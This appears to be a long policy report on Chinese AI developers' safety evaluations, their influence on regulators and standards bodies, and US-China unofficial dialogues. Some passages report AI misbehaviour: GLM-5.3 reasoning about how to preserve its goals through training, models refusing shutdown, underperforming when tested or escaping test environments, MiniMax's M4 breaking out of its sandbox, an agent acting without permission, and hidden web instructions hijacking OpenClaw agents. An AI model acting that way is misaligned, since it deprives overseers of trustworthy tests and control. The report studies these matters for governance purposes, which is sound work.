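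A company can fill some of the gaps by answering the institute's survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Five companies did, and Z.AI was the only Chinese one. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Four others depend on whether a company supports or takes part in particular initiatives: the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. China doesn't belong to the G7 or the EU, and a company can run careful safety tests without supporting a ban.

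But these five indicators don't explain the low scores. If the experts had weighted all ten equally, each could add at most 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. Full marks on all five would add about 0.36, which would lift DeepSeek from an F to a D-. The survey alone could account for the tiny difference between Z.AI and Alibaba, so their order isn't meaningful.

Language may matter more than the survey. Chinese companies publish some of their safety work only in Chinese, and translations can get company names wrong. The English version of the alliance's commitments in AGORA, the American policy archive, lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Someone who searched it for the usual names would conclude that neither company had signed. The institute tried to reduce this kind of bias by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation for each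 area. The explanation may have helped the companies, because the institute writes that their ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own safety work.

The Chinese companies got their best grades for current harms, where grades depend most on tests of the models themselves. Z.AI and Alibaba did better there than Meta. One reviewer found Alibaba's results on safety benchmarks stronger than expected, and reviewers also credited it with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse on the benchmarks than the other companies. Except for DeepSeek, the Chinese companies' test results are better than what they have published would suggest.

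The index came out before Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August and DeepSeek's risk policy in December. DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI for an independent assessment of a later version of its V4 Pro model, a kind of outside review that the institute found almost no company obtains. These three steps should raise the Chinese companies' scores in the next edition if reviewers apply the same standards.

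### Outside tests of Chinese models

Outside tests avoid some of these problems, because a model's behavior doesn't depend on what its developer publishes. But some evaluators measured what a Chinese model can do at its best, while others measured how it tends to behave.

The results agree fairly well on ability. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, which is close to Epoch AI's average gap of seven months. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the restrictions on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in showing that American companies are ahead and that the restrictions work. Epoch AI has no such role, so the agreement makes it unlikely that politics distorted CAISI's estimate much.

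The evidence on hacking supports the same conclusion. In the British and American test, Kimi K3 succeeded in none of the 41 tasks, while the closed models succeeded in about 20. Chance can't explain that difference. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, Kimi K3's true success rate would very probably be below 7 percent, compared with nearly 50 percent for the closed models.

That result for Kimi K3 does not hold for Chinese models in general, since GLM-5.3 did much better on the same benchmark in Z.AI's own tests. Evaluators would need MiniMax's cooperation to check what it reported about M4, because the public version lacks some of the abilities that made the original dangerous.

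A less capable model can still be dangerous if its safeguards are weak, because a criminal may get more help from an eight-month-old model that answers every question than from a better one that refuses. The gap in months is therefore a poor predictor of which country's models criminals will prefer.

In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions during training will shape future models. Training adjusts a model according to how it behaves, so a model that understands this could choose its behavior to keep its current goals. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could equally preserve bad goals.

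This is a warning sign, not evidence that GLM-5.3 is out of control. It happened only occasionally, and the model appeared to be trying to do what Z.AI intended. But if a model can choose its behavior with future training in mind, anyone who relies on test scores has to consider whether it might do the same in a safety test. Shanghai AI Lab had already given some reasoning models a yellow rating for deception in 2025, so both Chinese and foreign evaluators have found reasons to take this problem seriously.

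CAICT's tests concentrate on more ordinary failures. CAICT found that current language models make things up in more than 10 percent of their answers, and that models which also handle images or sound do so in more than 30 percent. Its safety benchmark, developed with more than 30 organizations, uses over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. The report gives the rates of made-up answers as minimums for models in general and doesn't name the worst models, so a regulator could use the figures to set priorities, but they wouldn't help a hospital choose between Qwen and GLM.

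Almost all of these evaluators have a stake in the results. CAICT runs the secretariat of an alliance that includes the companies it tests, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for its assessment but could not change the findings, and Z.AI employees helped write Concordia's framework for open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute wants governments and companies to take extreme risks more seriously, and low grades help its case. Apollo's work attracts more attention when models behave strangely.

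Findings deserve the most confidence when evaluators with opposing interests agree on them or when anyone can check them. American officials and independent researchers agree that Chinese models trail by several months. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so Z.AI or a Chinese institute could look for the reasoning that Apollo described and publish what it finds. The results on made-up answers are harder to verify because CAICT doesn't name the models, and the grades for company governance are harder to verify because the Future of Life Institute depends on what companies choose to disclose.

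## How companies influence Chinese regulators and standards

Chinese AI companies help write many of the technical documents that regulators later apply to them. They do this mainly through the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry, but the foreign ministry and the planning commission are more likely to lead talks with other governments. Information from an engineer at Z.AI or Alibaba about a dangerous model may therefore have to pass through several institutions before it reaches a Chinese negotiator.

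### Who decides what in Beijing

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese agencies. Sheehan warns that parts of the guide are informed speculation because outsiders have trouble following the rivalries between these agencies.

| Body | Main work on AI | What Sheehan thinks it could best discuss with Americans |
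|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Writes and enforces most of the binding rules | Mandatory tests and standards for frontier models |
| Industry ministry (MIIT) | Oversees industrial uses of AI; co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies technical support | Practical uses and industry standards |
| Planning commission (NDRC) | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | AI policy as a whole, perhaps as head of the delegation |
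| Science ministry (MOST) | Advises the leadership on science and funds major projects | Where AI research is heading and its long-term effects |
| Foreign ministry (MFA) | Leads AI diplomacy | International governance, perhaps as head of the delegation |

Three other ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for weaknesses that hackers could use. The Ministry of Commerce deals with export controls, so it matters to any company that wants to publish a powerful model's weights.

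The CAC and the industry ministry have the most regular contact with developers. Companies have to register their models with the CAC before launch, and they meet the industry ministry through CAICT and the AIIA. The CAC also has direct access to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. For most of the past five years it focused mainly on political content, but in the last two it has also turned to psychological harm, cyberattacks and AI agents.

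According to Sheehan, the leadership asked the planning commission to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, but never announced the request. Since mid-2023 the commission has appeared second among the agencies that sign important AI rules.

Foreign governments face a recurring problem, according to Sheehan, because the Chinese officials who are best at talking to Americans often have little power, and the powerful ones often have little experience of such talks. The CAC knows the most about mandatory model tests but has seldom discussed technical matters with foreign officials. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side in 2024, and its arms control department now coordinates the ministry's work on AI. The department's diplomats probably know more about treaties than about how developers test models, and would need the CAC or the companies to explain the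 testing.

### Writing standards with TC260

Companies take part in rule-making most directly through TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. Its standards matter in practice even when they are formally voluntary. For example, companies use the content tests in one such standard to register a chatbot.

Companies contribute engineers, draft text and knowledge of what is practical. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely that the committee published for comment in January, names 22 organizations as drafters. Six are technology companies: ByteDance's Volcano Engine, the video company Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and Ant Group. They are listed last, after ministry data centers, state testing institutes and two state-owned banks.

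DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax are not on the list. This is only one guide, and it covers using AI rather than building it. But large companies can more easily spare staff for committee work, so TC260 may hear less from the younger companies that publish some of China's strongest open-weight models.

State-linked institutions also run the group that now matters most, and none of its five leaders represents a company. In March 2026, TC260 set up the AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9, to take over work that had previously shared a group with quantum computing and other new technologies. According to *AI Safety in China*, WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency center CNCERT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state center that evaluates information security.

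At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. He also suggested that countries could recognize each other's test results, which would help companies that sell abroad. TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, included human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, personal data and grading the risks of AI applications, but did not list biological weapons or loss of control as separate subjects. A company with worrying results on either would have to raise them in a project on another subject or wait for a new project.

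### Testing and drafting with CAICT and the AIIA

CAICT does several jobs that many countries would split among different organizations. It advises the industry ministry, writes safety benchmarks, tests models and runs the AIIA's secretariat. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, IT之家 reports. Companies give CAICT examples of their safety work and help it develop tests, and CAICT decides what to use. The results of this work include benchmarks, industry standards and the safety commitments that companies signed in 2024.

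Companies are probably more willing to talk to CAICT because it doesn't name the models in its test results. In 2025 it published results only on made-up answers and the security of coding models, although its 2024 benchmark covered more. *AI Safety in China* doesn't explain why. Companies may have preferred the narrower scope, or CAICT may not have had good tests for the rest.

An industry group can also start a rule itself. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a different body from the AIIA, described the process in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state television broadcaster CCTV, republished by the state radio network's 央广网. The alliance brings together security companies and their customers to write a "group standard" for its members. If the standard works well, the government may turn it into an industry or national standard. Companies that have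 already built their products around the group standard then have a head start.

### Comments, research papers and meetings with leaders

Companies that don't help write a rule can still comment on the draft. The best-known case is the 2023 regulation on generative AI. Its first draft was more restrictive than the final version, which gave equal emphasis to development and safety (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

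Singer and colleagues connect the loosening of the rules to the Party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns, and Sheehan also points to the leadership's alarm about the American lead. The companies had good reason to want looser rules too, but Chinese agencies generally don't publish all the comments they receive, so outsiders can't check which sentences in the rules a company asked for.

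Companies also need staff to comment on planned standards. In March 2026 the industry ministry invited comments on 121 planned industry standards at once, according to a headline listed with 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). One covered the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI agents to outside tools and data. Alibaba can assign people to read such plans, but a start-up with one lawyer probably can't read them all.

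Large companies also make their case through research, often with a university. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a discussion draft on AI governance by Alibaba and I-AIIG, a Tsinghua University institute, argues that Chinese government, industry and academia had reached a basic consensus on governing generative AI. I-AIIG's head, Xue Lan, is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main ways for policy ideas to reach Chinese leaders. A paper like this therefore gives Alibaba a respected partner with access to the government, although that partner can reject or soften anything that looks like lobbying.

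Companies sometimes work with partners that are part of the state. In September 2025, Huawei, Ant Group and China Telecom published a paper on the security of AI agents with several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025). Six months later, the ministry's institute supplied a vice-chair of WG9, which made agent safety one of its priorities. The paper may have contributed to that choice, but by then agents had become a national concern for other reasons.

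Meeting the country's leaders is the most direct way for a company to influence policy, but the fewest people can use it. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping. No ministry or committee had to approve what he told them, but nobody has published it. In those months, the leaders publicly called for spreading AI quickly and depending less on foreign technology. Liang may have influenced that message, or the leaders may have invited him because his company already fit it.

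### The AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024 to 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is the best document for examining company influence, because the committee has published a new version every September since 2024 and the versions differ considerably. Version 1.0 (2024) was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build agreement among governments, companies and researchers.

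| Version | Main subjects | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Faults in AI systems and dangers in their use | Little discussion |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | More on jobs, weapons knowledge and loss of control; a system for grading risks | Flaws can spread to other models; criminals can train malicious versions |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Separate sections on agents and robots; attacks that AI carries out by itself | People can remove safeguards, and nobody can update every copy; closed models have faults too |

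The CAC guided the work on version 2.0. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) report that the acknowledgments of version 2.0 list Alibaba and Huawei, along with research laboratories, universities and the main technical organizations close to the government. Lin's (2025) article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, also mentions "leading enterprises" among the drafters. The acknowledgments show that the companies took part, but not what they asked for or whether they got it.

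Version 2.0 contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights. Both companies had published open-weight models by then, and might have been expected to keep such warnings out of the text. The proposed remedy was very mild, asking only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. The companies may have accepted the warning but resisted stricter remedies. It is just as possible that nobody had a better remedy, since developers everywhere have trouble protecting a model after they publish it.

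The notice announcing version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework gives less detail about who worked on it. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two state bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support center, but mentions companies only as a group.

Several passages in version 3.0 would please Chinese developers, most strikingly one on open and closed models. TC260 still warns that people can remove an open model's safeguards, but it also lists the faults of closed models. It says that their makers set the safety rules alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, users can't adjust them, and the models often misjudge the situation. The last point recalls the closed models that refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs two months earlier. Sheehan and Singer mention no similar criticism in their account of version 2.0.

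TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority" and promises regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies may make mistakes without the usual penalties. Developers who find the rules burdensome would welcome both. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a risk to the supply of chips and software, and developers say much the same about American chip restrictions.

None of this proves that companies changed the text. The Chinese government has its own reasons to oppose American export controls and to promote the open models that made Chinese AI popular abroad. TC260 could also have taken the argument for open models from other influential sources that had already made it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued in February 2025 that openness makes problems easier to find. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented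 open models as a form of cooperation that goes beyond competition.

The clearest match in wording in version 3.0 is instead with a statement by the Party leadership. After a meeting on AI in April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking group, called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", as Singer and colleagues quote it. TC260 now uses the same three phrases in its principle on preventing loss of control.

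Published incidents also seem to have had an effect. Version 3.0 has a box on unexpected behavior, which TC260 says it based on industry reports. The box describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. American companies have reported much of this kind of behavior. First-hand experience can therefore reach Chinese regulators without a meeting if a company publishes it in enough detail.

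Better evidence of influence would be a draft from before a company commented, the company's comment, and a later draft that adopted it. A drafter's account of the discussion would also help. Without either, the record supports only the claim that large companies take part and that the result often suits them.

Whether companies influence the framework matters because parts of it become rules. TC260 published a plan for standards four months after version 1.0 and finished some standards on labeling AI-generated content within the next nine months. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. A company that wanted to affect how regulators classify its models could have volunteered then.

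Even the voluntary parts can affect companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called version 3.0 a ruler that officials can use to measure companies, and said companies that follow it may win customers' trust. One of the researchers behind it told CCTV, in the report that 央广网 republished, that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. The researcher didn't say who would pay for the verification or what would happen to a company that failed.

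### How OpenClaw led to rules for agents

Chinese authorities can act much faster than this yearly cycle suggests. In early 2026, Chinese users rapidly took up OpenClaw, open-source software for running an AI agent with access to the owner's files, accounts and programs. They began to speak of "raising lobsters", after the software's symbol.

The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first warning on February 5, about insecure versions of the software. In mid-March CNCERT described more specific dangers. For example, hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent leak data, or the agent could misunderstand its owner or install a malicious plug-in. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which also warned that agents could spread false information. The manual soon had more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

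*AI Safety in China* reports that, after the warnings, CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal. The AIIA focused on the cloud companies that host OpenClaw for customers, collecting examples of good practice and testing the services' security.

Targeting the cloud companies was sensible because a regulator can't inspect every laptop with OpenClaw on it, but a few large providers can change the settings for many users at once. They also see which settings fail in practice. It may also help the providers commercially, since customers could come to see a tested cloud service as safer than running the software at home.

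Companies had partly prepared for this. Thirteen of them signed AIIA promises on agent safety in early February, around the time of the first official warning. Ant Group and Tsinghua University later proposed a security framework for OpenClaw, and CAICT and two universities found a flaw in the software and published a fix. This gave officials useful technical help when they needed it. Companies are more likely to influence a rule when the agency writing it is short of time and expertise.

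Some of CNCERT's March warnings seem to have carried over into TC260's September classification of agent risks, which has four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and bad or stolen memories. The planning group includes misunderstood instructions and the tools group includes poisoned tools, both similar to risks CNCERT had described. By then CNCERT also had a vice-chair in WG9. The influence of practical experience on official text is easier to trace here than in the case of open weights, although it passed through a state agency and the public record doesn't show which company reported which failure.

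### Whether CnAISDA can act or only represent

Foreigners looking for a Chinese AI safety institute usually find CnAISDA, which was launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Sheehan traces its origin to 2024, when the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, and foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need their own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Several parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it, and China avoided choosing between them by linking existing institutions together.

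CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CCID, another research center under the industry ministry. Its best-known figures are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who doesn't appear on its website but publicly announced its launch. Singer and colleagues describe three kinds of members: universities, government-backed research centers and ministry research groups. AI companies are not members, but their views can reach CnAISDA through CAICT, which runs the companies' alliance, or through professors who work with them.

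Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. Its website was only in English. The word order in its name also seemed to depend on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

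However, several CnAISDA members do test models, and CAICT promised in July 2025 to use disclosure and testing to put CnAISDA's commitments into practice. CnAISDA may also have powerful government backing. People told Sheehan that it comes under the planning commission, and the head of one of the commission's centers spoke at CnAISDA's meeting in Shanghai that month.

But CAICT already tested models and ran the AIIA before CnAISDA existed, so this work doesn't show that the association can do anything new. The power to order a test, see a company's unpublished results or tell a developer to fix a problem would be new. Sheehan, writing about a year after Singer and colleagues, still couldn't tell whether CnAISDA had any power beyond that of its members. For now it seems best to treat it as a way to reach those members. A foreign government that wanted to know how GLM-5.3 behaved in testing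 would have to ask Z.AI.

### How the state influences companies

The government has far more power over the companies than they have over it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the market by refusing to register it. It also oversees the committee that writes the standards, so a company that criticizes a draft standard is criticizing an agency whose approval it will soon need.

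Executives also remember what happened after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later, the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial company he had founded. A campaign against technology companies followed and lasted into 2022. China's leaders have been friendlier since ChatGPT made them worry about falling behind, but companies know that their attitude could change again.

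This pressure probably affects what companies leave out more than what they say. A developer can safely complain about American chip controls or praise open models, because officials do the same. Saying that the political content tests waste engineers' time would be riskier. Official phrases in a company's statements therefore reveal little about what its staff think, and silence about a Chinese rule doesn't necessarily mean that the company agrees with it.

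The state also influences what companies work on. Version 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility for safety at every stage from a product's design to its withdrawal. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support center, told CCTV in its report on the new framework that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Companies can guess from such remarks what regulators will ask about next. They will probably move people to those problems, perhaps away from ones that worry their engineers more.

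State control has limits, partly because officials don't always tell companies what they want, as may have happened with the plans for export controls in July 2026. The state also doesn't hide every embarrassing fact about Chinese AI. The state-run Global Times reported M4's attack on MiniMax's systems under a headline about Chinese companies strengthening their security, which may have made the admission easier to print.

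## What company experts bring to unofficial dialogues

In unofficial talks, staff of Chinese AI companies can describe a problem directly to American experts instead of relying on CAICT or a ministry to pass it on. Such talks were already common when the two governments agreed to open official ones. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of them at think tanks and universities. But most participants are scholars and former officials, and very few contributions in the public record can be traced to a Chinese AI developer.

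### How a Track 2 meeting works

Usually one institution from each country organizes the talks and invites its own team. In the best-documented series on AI, the organizers are the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

Foundations often fund unofficial dialogues. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of this series. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, cares most about military AI, which is also the series' main subject, though both institutions had their own reasons for choosing it.

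The teams meet in neutral countries, sometimes alongside a larger event such as the Munich Security Conference. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) records a public discussion in January 2025 at which several participants explained their methods. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, said the teams met privately for a few years before they published anything about them. This privacy eased some of the pressure, as did dinners and conversations between sessions.

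Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos on how each understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful memos described how AI systems fail. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said the Chinese side also drew on a pool of more than 20 experts. They met among themselves between rounds, and not all of them attended every round. A company engineer could therefore help prepare the Chinese position without meeting the Americans.

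Afterwards the organizers may publish nothing, a list of terms, a joint statement or a set of recommendations.

### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The series began after CISS held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Brookings proposed a dialogue to Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the first round took place that October. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Each side had also published three reports on terminology.

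The teams use war games to discuss subjects that would otherwise be too sensitive. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution started with simple scenarios, such as the accidental use of a weapon that relies on AI. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. At later in-person meetings, Chinese and American participants played on the same team. The two sides also took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider learned something about each side's worries from its choices.

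The focus on national security favors former officials and military experts. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, lists think tanks, scholars and retired officers among those who can discuss risk, ethics and crisis decisions in Track 2, but he does not mention companies. The clearest link to industry is Meserole, on the American side, who had taken part in all 11 rounds by January 2025. By then he was running the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American AI developers.

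An exchange at the January 2025 discussion suggests what the talks lose without Chinese developers. Ryan Hass of Brookings said the Chinese participants seemed more skeptical that AGI (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking) would arrive soon or at all. Dong Ting of CISS attributed the difference partly to philosophy and added that many Chinese researchers and companies were focusing on practical systems instead of debating whether AI would surpass people.

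That may well have been true of most Chinese companies, but DeepSeek described itself as a team exploring AGI, and it released R1 ten days later. An American who relied on Dong's summary could have misjudged what China's most important start-up was trying to build, and someone from DeepSeek could easily have corrected that impression. By August 2026, the heads of DeepSeek and other leading developers had become much more open about pursuing AGI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) noted that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie had both recently discussed AGI in public.

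### Who represents industry in the other series

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round was in Beijing on October 28–31, 2025. The discussions were off the record, but the organizers published a consensus document naming all the delegates (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025), so readers can count how many came from industry.

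| | Chinese delegation | American delegation |
|---|---|---|
| All delegates | 16 | 8 |
| Companies and investment funds | 3 | 4 |
| Trade association staff | 2 | 1 |
| Developers of frontier models | 0 | 0 |

The Chinese company group includes the Green Fund's chairman, an executive at the silicon wafer maker NSIG, and Wang Hongmei, who sits on several corporate boards. The American group includes an insurance executive, two investors and Paul Triolo, a consultant who later helped write the observations from the 2026 Shanghai conference. Counting two more Chinese delegates who advise an electronics trade association would raise the Chinese total from five to seven. None of the delegates represents Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI or Google.

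The delegates seem to have seen this as a problem. They recommended bringing AI companies into future dialogues and starting a separate dialogue on commercial uses of AI and good safety practice. They also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, which would continue despite tensions between the two governments.

In 2026, Graylin, Triolo and their colleagues expected proposals based on loss of control to make little progress with Chinese regulators. They saw better prospects for cooperation against criminals who use AI for hacking or for biological or chemical attacks. Dialogue between laboratories might avoid the difficulty with loss of control, since engineers can discuss a failed test before their regulators become interested in it.

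The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have a better record of involving Chinese industry. Leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, convened the first meeting in October 2023 and the second in Beijing in March 2024. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that several Chinese industry representatives attended the second. Participants at the Beijing meeting drafted a statement on red lines for AI, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Zhu Yibo of StepFun signed the statement from the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai. His signature is one of the few public links between a named person at a Chinese developer and a text from such talks.

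A company's experience could reach officials directly at a Track 1.5 meeting. The Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, held the third meeting of their Track 1.5 series in Beijing on August 25, 2026. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) reports that about 40 people took part, including business representatives. *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (MLex, 2026) lists AI, trade and political trust among the planned subjects. Neither account names a Chinese AI company, and with about 40 people and several subjects, any engineer there would have had little time to explain a technical problem.

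The World AI Conference in Shanghai offers more chances for such explanations, because developers already attend to exhibit their models. Concordia AI called the 2025 conference a hub for workshops and policy dialogues, and in July 2026 it held a forum there on frontier models and agents. Its summary featured five speakers: Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the UN official Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open weights, self-improving AI and global governance. None of the five worked for a company, although Zhou's laboratory builds and tests models.

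In May 2024, Concordia AI counted eight dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, two of them mainly about frontier safety. Like Xu and Sun, it found few participants from industry. By September 2026 its count was 12, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI safety. Kimmel doesn't say when Concordia made the new count or whether it used the same definition, so the increase is uncertain. Some dialogues are also hard to follow from outside. For example, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes talks between Chinese and American AI experts, but the biography published with Singer and Munga (2026) doesn't say who attends.

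### An Alibaba researcher on the Tsinghua podcast

CISS raised the question of company experience in a podcast on May 26, 2026, shortly after Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI. Xiao Qian hosted Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and two scholars, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Yao Xu of Fudan University.

Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) records that the group spent about six minutes on how industry can bring first-hand experience to Track 2 talks. The group also discussed how Chinese and American technical communities could cooperate on frontier safety and the governance of open-source AI. The published notes don't attribute any view to Fu, so they don't show what Fu thought Alibaba could share.

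Fu directs the AI governance center at Alibaba's research institute and heads a research group for the company's technology ethics committee. Someone in that position could probably explain how the committee reviews a product and where the rules cause trouble. The other participants might need to hear from the engineers who ran a hacking test to learn how a particular Qwen model behaved in it.

CISS introduced all the guests as experienced in Track 2 talks, so Fu has probably taken part in some. The podcast also shows that a large Chinese developer will let a policy researcher discuss the subject in public. That is useful to anyone planning to invite Alibaba, but it is little evidence of how frank its staff would be in private.

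### Facts about practice

Company experts can tell other participants about their business, such as which tests they run, what a safeguard costs or where supplies run short. The best example, in the October 2025 consensus document, concerns chips rather than safety tests. The delegates wrote that heat, energy, cooling and materials now limit computing capacity more than "process nodes", the successive generations of chipmaking technology. They also warned that governments may not understand the commercial ties between Chinese and American suppliers, and may disrupt ordinary business when they try to look tough.

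The delegation included a wafer executive and the executive secretary of China's semiconductor association, so these points may well come from industry experience. A dean of integrated circuits from Peking University also attended and could have made the first point. The claim about process nodes also serves Chinese chipmakers' interests, because American controls restrict their access to the most advanced nodes. Listeners would need to compare it with evidence from companies that don't share that interest.

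There is no comparable public example from a Chinese model developer, but the early memos on how AI fails show what one could look like. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote those memos from a general understanding of the technology, whereas a company could describe a failure it had seen, such as M4's escape from its sandbox, what its engineers noticed first, and which precaution didn't work. Another developer could then check its own systems for the same weakness.

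### Tests of whether a proposal is workable

Diplomats can agree to a commitment that nobody knows how to carry out. The delegates in October 2025, for example, proposed that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers. For that promise to work, a government has to find out who was responsible for an attack. A company that runs such centers could explain what a government could learn from its records, but neither delegation included a major cloud company.

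A related problem had affected a 2015 agreement in which the US and Chinese governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on the hackers' intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge.

Lu Chuanying drew a similar lesson at the January 2025 discussion. Lu said cyberspace experts had worked for years on rules for responsible state behavior, but countries accused each other of breaking the rules because they lacked the technology to verify compliance. Lu thought AI governance had started better because people were paying more attention to the technical side.

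Company staff have already examined shared proposals in detail, but in standards work rather than Track 2 dialogues. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a nongovernmental organization, released one standard for testing the security of language models and another for applications built on generative AI. Ant Group employees wrote most of the first. Staff from companies including Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote or reviewed the two standards. Concordia's account shows that Chinese and American developers can work on the same tests when the task is narrow enough, but it doesn't show what each company changed.

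Track 2 participants could use company experts in the same way. The October 2025 delegates thought the two countries could realistically make their testing methods compatible before trying to agree on uniform standards. This seems sound, since a Chinese laboratory could accept an American hacking test without accepting American rules on when to release a model. The people who run the tests are best placed to judge whether their results are comparable.

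### Shared vocabulary

The glossaries are the clearest product of the Brookings and Tsinghua talks. Each team defines the terms separately, so that readers can see where the meanings differ. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) appeared that August, and Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. The nine came from the twelfth round of talks, held in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 terms for discussion there and defined nine.

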